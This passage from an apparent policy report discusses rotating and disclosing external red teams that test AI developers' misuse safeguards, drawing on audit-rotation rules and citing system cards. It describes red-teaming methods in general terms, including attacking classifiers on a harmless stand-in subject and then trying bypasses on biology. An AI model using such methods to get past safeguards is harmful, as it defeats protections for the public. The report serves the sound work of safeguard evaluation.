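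A weaker form already exists in European finance, where large financial firms have to undergo threat-led penetration tests. In these tests, testers attack a firm's live systems using the methods of likely real attackers. The firm chooses its own testers, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) bars it from hiring them if the authority overseeing the test thinks they fall short of the requirements. For example, external testers need at least five references from earlier assignments and a manager with at least five years' experience. These requirements keep out unqualified teams, but a firm could still choose the friendliest qualified team every time.

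Assignment also works only if the testers accept it. UK AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing and voluntary. An assigning body could ask AISI to test another developer's safeguards, but neither AISI nor that developer would have to agree. And if the only qualified firms already know the developer well, even a random draw will select a returning team.

### Rotation rules in auditing and finance

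In 2003 the American stock market regulator, the SEC (2003), limited how many consecutive years certain audit partners can serve the same company. According to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work, must leave after five years and stay away for five. Others on the team can serve for seven years and must then stay away for two. The audit firm itself can stay indefinitely.

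The European Union requires both audit partners and audit firms to rotate. Key partners must leave after seven years and cannot return for three. The firm must leave after ten years, unless its country allows an extension, and cannot return for four. The EU says it limits firms' terms to address the familiarity threat.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to do penetration tests, normally at least every three years. To let firms use their in-house expertise, it allows them to test with their own staff if, among other conditions, the authority approves and they bring in external testers for every third test. A firm that tests every three years could therefore go nine years between external tests. The largest banks, which DORA calls significant, have to use external testers every time.

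| Rule | Who has to change | Longest stretch | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audits | Lead and concurring partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| US audits | Other partners the rule covers | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU audits | Key partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audits | The audit firm | 10 years, or up to 20 after a public tender and 24 with joint auditors | 4 years |
| EU penetration tests in finance | Internal testers | 2 tests in a row | 1 test |

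DORA and the Commission's detailed standards don't require a different external firm each time, so a bank could comply by hiring the same one for decades. Requiring external testers helps guard against testers who are too close to their employer, but it doesn't bring in new techniques after the first outside test.

It isn't clear that changing the firm adds much to changing the people. Richard Hatfield, a professor at the University of Alabama, told Treasury & Risk that he and two colleagues had found that auditors and clients become more familiar over time, but that rotating firms had no significant advantage over rotating individual auditors. But in the same article, the head of the American audit watchdog complained that its reviews still found "seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors after years of compulsory partner rotation. Studies of how long partners serve also have mixed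 results. The evidence from auditing is therefore too weak to show that a developer must change firms.

Changing firms probably matters more for red teams than for auditors, whose methods are largely standardised, because two red-teaming firms may use completely different attack software. This is a guess, but a developer could check it by comparing two firms' logs before paying for the change.

The time limits don't suit red teaming well either. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, so a five-year limit would not have removed it until 2030. By July 2026 it had already done several rounds of testing on several models. Limits for red teams should be set in rounds, because in each round the testers may miss the same flaws again and the developer gets more of their attacks to train on.

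### Who counts as new

The audit rules are more useful as a guide to closing loopholes, such as the one that opens when a partner changes firms. Under official answers on the SEC's rule, reproduced by PwC (2003), a lead partner who has spent three years with a client and then joins the firm that takes over the audit may lead it for only two more years. The rule is partly meant to provide a fresh look, which that partner can't offer. Red-teamers change jobs often, so a developer that replaces one specialist firm with another may get some of the same people again. The developer should count rounds for each person as well as for each firm.

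A short break can also make a returning tester seem new. CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, strongly recommends that if an auditor returns after less than four years away, the earlier years should still count towards the limit. A red-teamer who sits out one round may come back rested, but will still have the same techniques. Counting that person as new would be more reasonable after the developer has rebuilt the safeguards, though even then it may not be justified.

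When one audit firm buys another, the EU counts them as one firm, so a company can't reset the limit on how long it can keep an auditor by moving to a firm that its old auditor has bought. The SEC's rules also temporarily bar a firm from auditing a client if certain managers at the client were on the firm's audit team within the previous year. An AI developer would create a similar problem if it hired its best red-teamer to run its safeguards, then asked that person's old colleagues to attack them. The colleagues may be very good at it, but they wouldn't be fresh testers.

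Developers also need a rule for classifying teams that mix new and returning testers. In the EU's financial tests, a team with both internal and external testers counts as internal. If a developer followed the same principle, a team of four newcomers and one returning tester would count as returning, unless the newcomers had worked separately and reported their own findings.

### What to tell the newcomers, and when

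A developer can save a new team a lot of time by giving it all the earlier reports on the first day. The team will know which attacks have failed and which parts of the system the developer has repaired. But it will also know how the earlier testers divided the system into parts, what they thought worth trying and what they considered harmless. If the earlier testers ignored image uploads for three rounds, image uploads won't appear in the reports, and the new team may well ignore them too.

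If the developer tells the team nothing, the team has to work out by trial and error what the developer could have explained quickly. It will also spend some of its time on attacks that stopped working long ago.

The better choice is to separate facts about the product from opinions about its weaknesses, and to hand them over at different times. A fresh tester with 80 hours could work like this:

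1. In the first 24 hours, the tester learns how the testing interface works, what the policies prohibit, what is in scope and how the developer will grade a bypass. The developer writes these instructions anew, because old instructions can carry the old team's assumptions.
2. For the next 40 hours, the tester attacks without seeing any earlier findings, repairs or list of known weaknesses.
3. The tester hands in a log and a list of findings, which nobody may change afterwards.
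4. The tester then receives the full file and spends the last 16 hours using it, for example by combining an old attack with a new one or by testing a repair that looks too narrow.

The developer can use the list from step 3 to estimate how much both teams missed, provided the other team attacked the same version without seeing the list. Findings from step 4 are useful for repairs, but they are not independent of the old team's work. If a newcomer rediscovers an old bypass during the uninformed hours, the developer learns that the weakness was never repaired or that the repair has failed.

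In the EU, an outgoing audit firm must give its successor access to its detailed reports on earlier years to ensure a smooth transition. This makes sense for an audit because the new firm mostly has to understand the same accounts. But much of the reason for hiring a new red team is that it may understand the system differently from its predecessors, and reading their reports could reduce that difference.

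The financial penetration tests come closer to the staged design. Under the European Commission's standards, if the testers get stuck and have no reasonable alternative, test managers can give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them continue. The testers plan for possible leg-ups before the attack begins. A developer could do the same, for example by agreeing beforehand that after 20 hours without progress, a newcomer may ask which layer is blocking the attack. The report then has to mention the help, because a criminal wouldn't have had it.

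The staged design can fail if the newcomers learn about old bypasses too early. An engineer may mention one on a call, or the newcomers may read about one in a published system card. The developer can't do anything about the system card, but it can have someone outside the repair team answer the newcomers' questions during the uninformed hours. There is also pressure to open the file early, especially if the first 30 hours have produced nothing and the launch is a week away.

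### A schedule for four rounds

Suppose a developer can afford 400 tester-hours in each of four rounds, or five testers with 80 hours each, and plans to release the model after round 4. In the early rounds it mostly needs repairs, and later it needs grounds for a claim that the safeguards work. The number of returning testers can fall accordingly:

| Round | Returning testers | Fresh testers | Main purpose |
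|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5 (400 hours) | Find weaknesses to repair |
| 2 | 3 (240 hours) | 2 (160 hours) | Check the first repairs |
| 3 | 2 (160 hours) | 3 (240 hours) | Check later repairs and see whether newcomers still get through |
| 4 | 1 (80 hours) | 4 (320 hours) | Support the claim about the finished safeguards |

No tester takes part in more than two rounds. Three testers from round 1 return in round 2, the two newcomers from round 2 return in round 3, and one newcomer from round 3 returns in round 4. The developer should draw the returning testers by lot or choose them before it sees any results, so that it can't select lucky or lenient testers.

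The returning testers try to break the repairs, first with the attacks they reported, then with variations. By round 3, nobody from round 1 is left, so software has to replay the oldest attacks. In every round after the first, one returning tester also has to brief the newcomers. This tester stays away from them until the newcomers have handed in their findings, then gives them the file and explains what the documents leave out.

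The schedule needs 14 different people, who spend 336 of the 1,600 hours (21%) on setup. Keeping the same five people throughout would take 120 hours of setup, and replacing everyone each round would take 480.

Whether the newcomers in round 4 find enough to make up for their setup time depends on how long setup takes. Suppose everyone has missed a weakness that has been there since round 1. In the earlier example, a team found easier weaknesses with probability 0.95 and harder ones with probability 0.45. Suppose those figures apply to the 280 hours of attacking that five newcomers have left after setup, and that each hour of attacking is equally likely to succeed.

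If the developer had kept the original five testers, they would have the full 400 hours in round 4. But nearly every weakness they had missed three times would be one that is harder for them to find, so their chance of finding it would be about 57%. Four equally skilled newcomers would have 224 hours left after setup, and their chance would be about 64%, assuming that which weaknesses are hard for them is unrelated to which are hard for the original team. If setup took six days instead of three, the newcomers' chance would fall to 49%, and the original five would be the better choice.

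That comparison overrates the original five because it ignores the three rounds the developer has spent training its safeguards against their attacks. It also overrates the newcomers, who will find many of the same things difficult. A developer that can cut setup from six days to three with better instructions may therefore gain more than one that searches widely for slightly better testers.

The worst outcome for this schedule is a serious bypass in round 4, because the developer will repair it and then release a version that no newcomer has attacked. If the launch date is fixed, the developer could hold back two of the four newcomers, and their combined 160 hours, until the first two have reported and it has made any repairs. Fewer people would test the first version, but two newcomers would test the repaired one.

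### When there is nobody else to hire

The schedule works only if 14 suitable people exist and the developer is allowed to show them the system, which may not be true for biological weapons. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, warns that information about such risks may be closely guarded and that developers may not be able to get the expertise they need. If a country has only a dozen cleared specialists who can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, most of them will soon have worked for every large developer.

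Auditing shows how a small market limits rotation. In 2003 the four largest firms audited over 78% of American public companies, and these clients accounted for 99% of public company sales. A large company that had to leave one of the four would probably have gone to another of them. In the GAO survey, 54% of the larger audit firms expected compulsory rotation to reduce the number of firms willing and able to compete.

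The best substitute in biology is to have different people do the attacking and the grading, since someone can be good at getting past a classifier without knowing any virology. Fresh attackers could work through an interface that shows them only whether the safeguards blocked a request, while the developer sends the answers to cleared specialists for grading. The same specialists can return for every round, because the new ideas come from the attackers. This makes the attackers slower, because they can't see whether an answer was useful, and the specialists may grow lenient over time. A second specialist could regrade a sample to check for leniency.

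Attackers can also practise on a harmless subject. If the developer temporarily sets its classifiers to block questions about a subject such as cheesemaking, people without clearance can attack them and read all the results. A bypass they find may not work on biology, where the safeguards are probably stronger, so a cleared tester has to try it on biology too. But trying ten promising ideas takes cleared testers much less time than thinking of them.

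In cybersecurity the two skills are harder to separate, because an attacker usually has to understand an exploit the model has written to tell whether it works. But many more people have these skills, and a developer can give them a simulated company network to attack. The shortage is mostly of people the developer trusts with unreleased models. The developer can start security checks on the round 4 testers during round 1, which costs little and is easy to forget.

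Developers could also exchange specialist testers. A tester who has spent two years on Anthropic's safeguards may be new to Google's, though the two companies would have to agree on what information the tester may take from one to the other. An exchange helps when Anthropic's safeguards have adapted to the tester's attacks, because Google hasn't trained its own on those attacks. It helps less if the tester has run out of ideas.

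If none of this is possible, the developer can keep its specialists and change as much else as it can, including the parts of the system each one attacks, the instructions and the software. It can add an attack program that it has never used for training. It can bring in one person with less experience each round, who should learn the subject from the specialists but develop attacks alone at first.

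The EU's financial rules also allow for shortages of testers. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire testers who don't meet every requirement if it takes steps to reduce the resulting risks and records what it did. A developer that can't find fresh specialists could do the same, recording whom it looked for, why it had to keep the old team and which substitutes it used.

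## Recording and disclosing earlier involvement

Suppose two developers each announce that an external red team found no serious bypass in its third round of testing. One developer had the same five testers in all three rounds and had trained its classifiers on every attack they reported. For the other, the red-teaming firm sent five new testers with different attack software for the third round. The second result is much better evidence of how well safeguards resist unfamiliar attackers, but nobody could tell that from the announcements.

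To judge how much to discount a result, readers need to know what the testers did before, what the developer did with that work, and what the testers stood to gain. Calling a team "returning" gives them little of this information.

### What to record

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Previous rounds and dates | The team may have missed the same weakness several times |
| People carried over | A firm can keep its name and change its staff, or the reverse |
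| Versions seen | A result on one version may not hold for the version the public uses |
| Attacks already used for repair | The safeguards may have come to fit these testers' techniques |
| Design advice | Testers may be judging their own ideas |
| Access | More access makes an empty round stronger evidence, but makes a bypass less typical of what an ordinary attacker could do |
| Hours | Finding nothing in 400 hours means more than finding nothing in 40 |
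| Payment | Testers may gain or lose from the result |
| Publication rights | Someone may have been able to remove or soften a finding |
| Who chose the testers | The developer may have picked lenient testers, or lucky ones |

The list of rounds should include those by other teams. Suppose the safeguards have a serious weakness and four firms each have an independent 70% chance of finding it. There is a 76% chance that at least one firm misses it, so a developer free to publish only its best round could usually choose one that missed the weakness.

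Continuous testing is hard to divide into rounds. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to a particular launch. The developer could then start a new entry whenever it gives the testers a new version. It should also record which version it released. Digital Watch reported that UK AISI couldn't verify that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. Someone who knew only that UK AISI had tested the model would probably assume it had verified them.

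The record needs information from both the developer and the testers. The developer knows which attacks it used for training, which it used only to check a repair, and which it never used. Testers usually don't know this, but they know about their own past jobs, bounty payments and advice to other companies. Both sides should write down what they know before the round starts and add the hours and findings at the end. If they decide who counts as a newcomer after seeing the results, a developer whose round found nothing has a reason to count as many newcomers as it can.

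### Separate records for people and firms

A firm on its first contract with a developer might send five testers, two of whom attacked the same safeguards last year for another firm and a third who won a bounty for bypassing them. The firm's record would show no earlier rounds, but the individual records would show that three of the five had earlier involvement. If those three worked 300 of the 400 hours, returning testers would do 75% of the work, even though the firm is new to the developer.

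If a firm in its fourth round sends five newcomers, their individual records will show no earlier involvement, and only the firm's record can show that they started with the old team's tools.

The record for each firm should cover contracts, payments, publication terms, software and shared notes. Each person's record should cover the rounds they worked on, their employers, any design advice they gave, bounties and any job offer from the developer, and it should be kept up when they change firms. Individual records matter most for bounties, where no firm keeps track of who has taken part before. In a system card from May 2026, Anthropic lists a live bug bounty among the prompt injection tests, and anyone who enters such a programme twice is a returning tester.

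The public doesn't need the testers' names, and publishing them could expose the testers to pressure from people who want a working jailbreak. Each tester could have a code that stays the same across rounds and firms, while someone outside the developer keeps the list that matches codes to names. The published version then only needs to give counts and hours. A tester whose contract forbids naming another client can still report having tested a different developer's safeguards in the past two years.

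### What present guidance asks for

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* with a template of questions for developers. In the institute's summary, a developer goes through five steps:

1. It states what its safeguards have to achieve, and against whom.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It documents evidence that they are good enough.
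4. It plans regular reassessments.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute considers third parties an important part of the third step. They can gather evidence themselves, as a red-teaming firm does, or assess the developer's evidence. In its summary, the institute doesn't distinguish third parties who are new to the safeguards from those who have tested them before, although a developer that follows the fourth step will soon have many returning testers. A developer that uses the template could attach the ten fields to its answers about evidence.

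*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research institute GovAI in 2026, recommends that developers report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass their safeguards and how capable the model remains afterwards. It also recommends that they report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the safeguards may differ, and explain how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge. None of the seven recommendations in GovAI's summary concerns the testers' earlier involvement.

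That could undermine the comparisons between companies that GovAI wants to make possible. Suppose a red team needs 20 hours to bypass one company's safeguards, and another team needs 12 hours at a second company. The second company's safeguards might well be stronger if it hired newcomers, while the first company's testers had done three earlier rounds and the company had trained on all their attacks.

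McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed checklist of the three in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society on how developers should report tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and describes red teaming as a different method that raises many of the same concerns.

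The STREAM checklist contains no question about evaluators' earlier involvement. It does cover several of the ten fields in some form, such as the exact model version and which safeguards were active. It also covers people when their performance affects the result. If experts grade the answers, the report should describe who they are and how far they agreed. If the model's score is compared with a human score, the report should describe the comparison group and how the organisers recruited its members.

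A version for red teaming could extend this to the testers, because a round that finds nothing measures their performance as well as the safeguards'. Another checklist item, on whether anyone notably disagreed about how to interpret the results, would be useful almost unchanged. It would show when a tester had called a bypass serious and the developer had called it moderate.

Outsiders can also use such a checklist to grade what companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which didn't exist when the developers wrote the reports. Someone could use the ten fields to grade reports on red teaming in the same way.

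### What readers can recover from system cards

OpenAI's system card for Astra is a good place to try this because it describes several outside testers. The table lists what OpenAI discloses in its passages on three of them. Gray Swan tested resistance to prompt injection, and the other two tested safeguards against misuse.

| Field | Four private red teams | SecureBio | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
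| Previous rounds and dates | Work across several launches, with no number or dates | A previous assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, with no date | A score for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not when Gray Swan measured it |
| Versions seen | Not given | Pre-release checkpoints and two configurations with safeguards | A checkpoint with safeguards switched on |
| Attacks already used for repair | A process for fixing findings, but no count | Not given | Not given |
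| Access | Grey-box, with feedback on blocking at different stages | A configuration with safeguards for the refusal test | Not given beyond the checkpoint |
| Hours | Not given | Not given | Up to 15 attempts per scenario, but no hours |
| People carried over, design advice, payment, publication rights, who chose the testers | Not given | Not given | Not given |

SecureBio's published rules and OpenAI's general statement on external testing could fill some of the gaps on payment and publication, but a reader would have to find them and guess which apply to this round.

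The omission of the outside teams' working hours is the hardest to excuse, because the private teams' round found nothing. OpenAI estimates the computing time for one part of its own automated red teaming, and an estimate of the outside teams' hours would be no more useful to an attacker.

Design advice is also difficult to trace when the advisers aren't named. OpenAI shared its scenarios for biological attacks with selected third parties for feedback. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, who helped it expand the list of safeguards it is considering for future models. Consulting such people is sensible, and they may not overlap with the testers. But OpenAI doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check whether someone who recommends a safeguard this year tests it next year.

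On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Internal and external teams tried to trick dots into leaking data or exceeding their instructions. OpenAI describes the red-teamers as deeply familiar with its models and systems, and presents this as a strength. Their familiarity probably did help them design realistic attacks. But the appendix merges the results of employees and outsiders, so readers can't give an employee's failed attack less weight than an outsider's.

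OpenAI has disclosed several of the missing fields on other occasions. It reported when the private firms started testing GPT-5.6 and how many hours UK AISI spent testing GPT-5.5. It also said it would select participants for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak bounty by invitation and application. So there seems to be no general obstacle to publishing dates, hours or selection methods. Anthropic also reports external red teaming of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and a shared list of fields would make it much easier to compare the two companies' results.

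Details left out of a public document may still be recorded internally. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of Astra's card as a public summary of an internal report, which informed the decision to release the model. The people who made that decision may have known exactly how many hours the four teams had worked.

### A model disclosure

Everything in this example is invented. A firm has just finished its third round of testing for a developer, and the developer publishes this:

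- **Result:** The testers reported no serious bypass and two moderate ones. The definition of "serious" hasn't changed since round 1.
- **Previous rounds:** The firm found nine serious bypasses of version 1 in February and three of version 2 in April, in rounds of about the same length. No other outside team has tested these safeguards.
- **People:** Five testers took part. Three of them also did rounds 1 and 2, one attacked version 1 in a bounty, and one had no earlier involvement and worked separately from the others.
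- **Versions:** The team tested version 3 from 6 to 24 July. We have since changed the settings of one classifier, and nobody outside the company has tested the change.
- **Attacks used for repair:** We trained the safeguards on all 12 serious bypasses from rounds 1 and 2, and on about 600 variations. None of the 12 worked on version 3.
- **Design advice:** Two of the testers recommended the new check on agents' tools, which we introduced in version 3.
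- **Access:** The testers could read our policies and see which layer had blocked a request. We switched off account bans.
- **Hours:** The testers worked 400 hours, including 340 hours of attacks: 250 on text conversations, 90 on agents' tools and none on image uploads. The newcomer did 56 of the 340.
- **Payment:** We paid a fixed fee, which didn't depend on the results. We haven't decided who will do round 4.
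- **Publication:** We could remove details that would help an attacker, but not findings. The firm may publish its own summary after launch.
- **Choice of testers:** We chose the firm, and the firm chose the people.

The developer might be tempted to summarise this as follows:

> Independent experts attacked our safeguards in three rounds and found no remaining way past them.

Almost every part of that sentence is misleading. The three rounds tested three different versions, and the experts got past two of them. Two of the testers were checking a feature they had recommended. The phrase "no remaining way" covers image uploads, which nobody attacked, and leaves out two moderate bypasses.

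The evidence supports a longer and less exciting conclusion:

> In 340 hours of attacks on text conversations and agents' tools, five testers found no serious bypass of version 3. Four of them had attacked earlier versions, and we had trained the safeguards on the firm's earlier attacks. The result is evidence that this firm's techniques no longer work easily. It is weaker evidence about attackers with other techniques, and no evidence about image uploads or the classifier settings we changed afterwards.

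The misleading sentence and the full disclosure can lead a reader to very different estimates. Suppose a reader starts with a 60% belief that the safeguards have a serious weakness. If the misleading sentence leads the reader to count three independent rounds that found nothing, each with a detection probability of 0.7, the estimate falls to 4%. With the full disclosure, the reader would count only round 3, and might lower its detection probability to between 0.3 and 0.5 because the developer had trained on the team's best attacks. The estimate would then be between 43% and 51%, and would apply only to the parts that the team attacked.

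### What has to stay confidential

Most of the model disclosure is safe to publish, since knowing the date of round 2 or the number of returning testers wouldn't help a criminal. The attacks, the classifiers' exact settings and the testers' names have to stay secret. The developer may have ordinary business reasons to withhold the fee amount, and readers don't need it if they know the fee was fixed.

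The hardest detail to handle is that the round did not test image uploads. This is one of the most important facts for readers, but it also shows attackers where to start. Ideally, the developer would test image uploads before publishing anything. If there is no time, the public version could say that the round left out at least one way of using the product, and the developer could name it once someone has tested it.

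McCaslin and colleagues suggest a way to deal with secrets like this one. The developer leaves the sensitive details out of its public report and gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. It then prints a statement from that third party in the report. For a red-team round, the third party would read the complete record, including the attack logs and the list that matches codes to names. It could then answer a few set questions:

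- Do the published counts and hours match the record?
- Has the developer listed every round on these safeguards, including the ones that went badly?
- Would a reader who saw the withheld parts be noticeably less confident in the safeguards?

The answer to the last question might be "yes, somewhat, because the team did not test one part of the product". With that answer, the public can adjust for the gap without attackers learning which part was untested.

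The third party that certifies the record of a testing round should also not have worked on that round. UK AISI has the expertise and security to certify these records, but it has tested OpenAI's safeguards many times, and it would be reviewing its own work if it certified a round it had done. Another government's institute or a different firm could read the records of those rounds, and the statement should disclose any earlier involvement that institute or firm has had.

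Developers already publish shortened versions of confidential documents. OpenAI has published a summary of its internal safeguards report, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of the August 2026 Risk Report. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers share their justification for relying on their safeguards with relevant third parties for criticism, and publish a version, redacted if necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations, which it says include red-teaming exercises. Developers could easily disclose a red team's earlier involvement in any of these documents.

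### Why disclosure isn't a remedy

If a developer filled in all ten fields but sent the same five people back for a tenth round, readers would know to discount the result, but not by how much. No one has published a measurement of how far a human red team's detection probability falls as the team returns to the same safeguards. One reader of the model disclosure might assume a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, and nothing in the disclosure would show which is right.

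Describing the round in more detail also wouldn't lower the estimate of the reader who chose 0.3, who would still think there is a 51% chance of a serious weakness. If the developer then hired a fresh team with a detection probability of 0.6, whose misses were unrelated to the old team's, and that team also found nothing, the estimate would fall to 30%. The developer can tell from the ten fields that it needs a team that hasn't worked with this firm, uses different software and will start with the image uploads.
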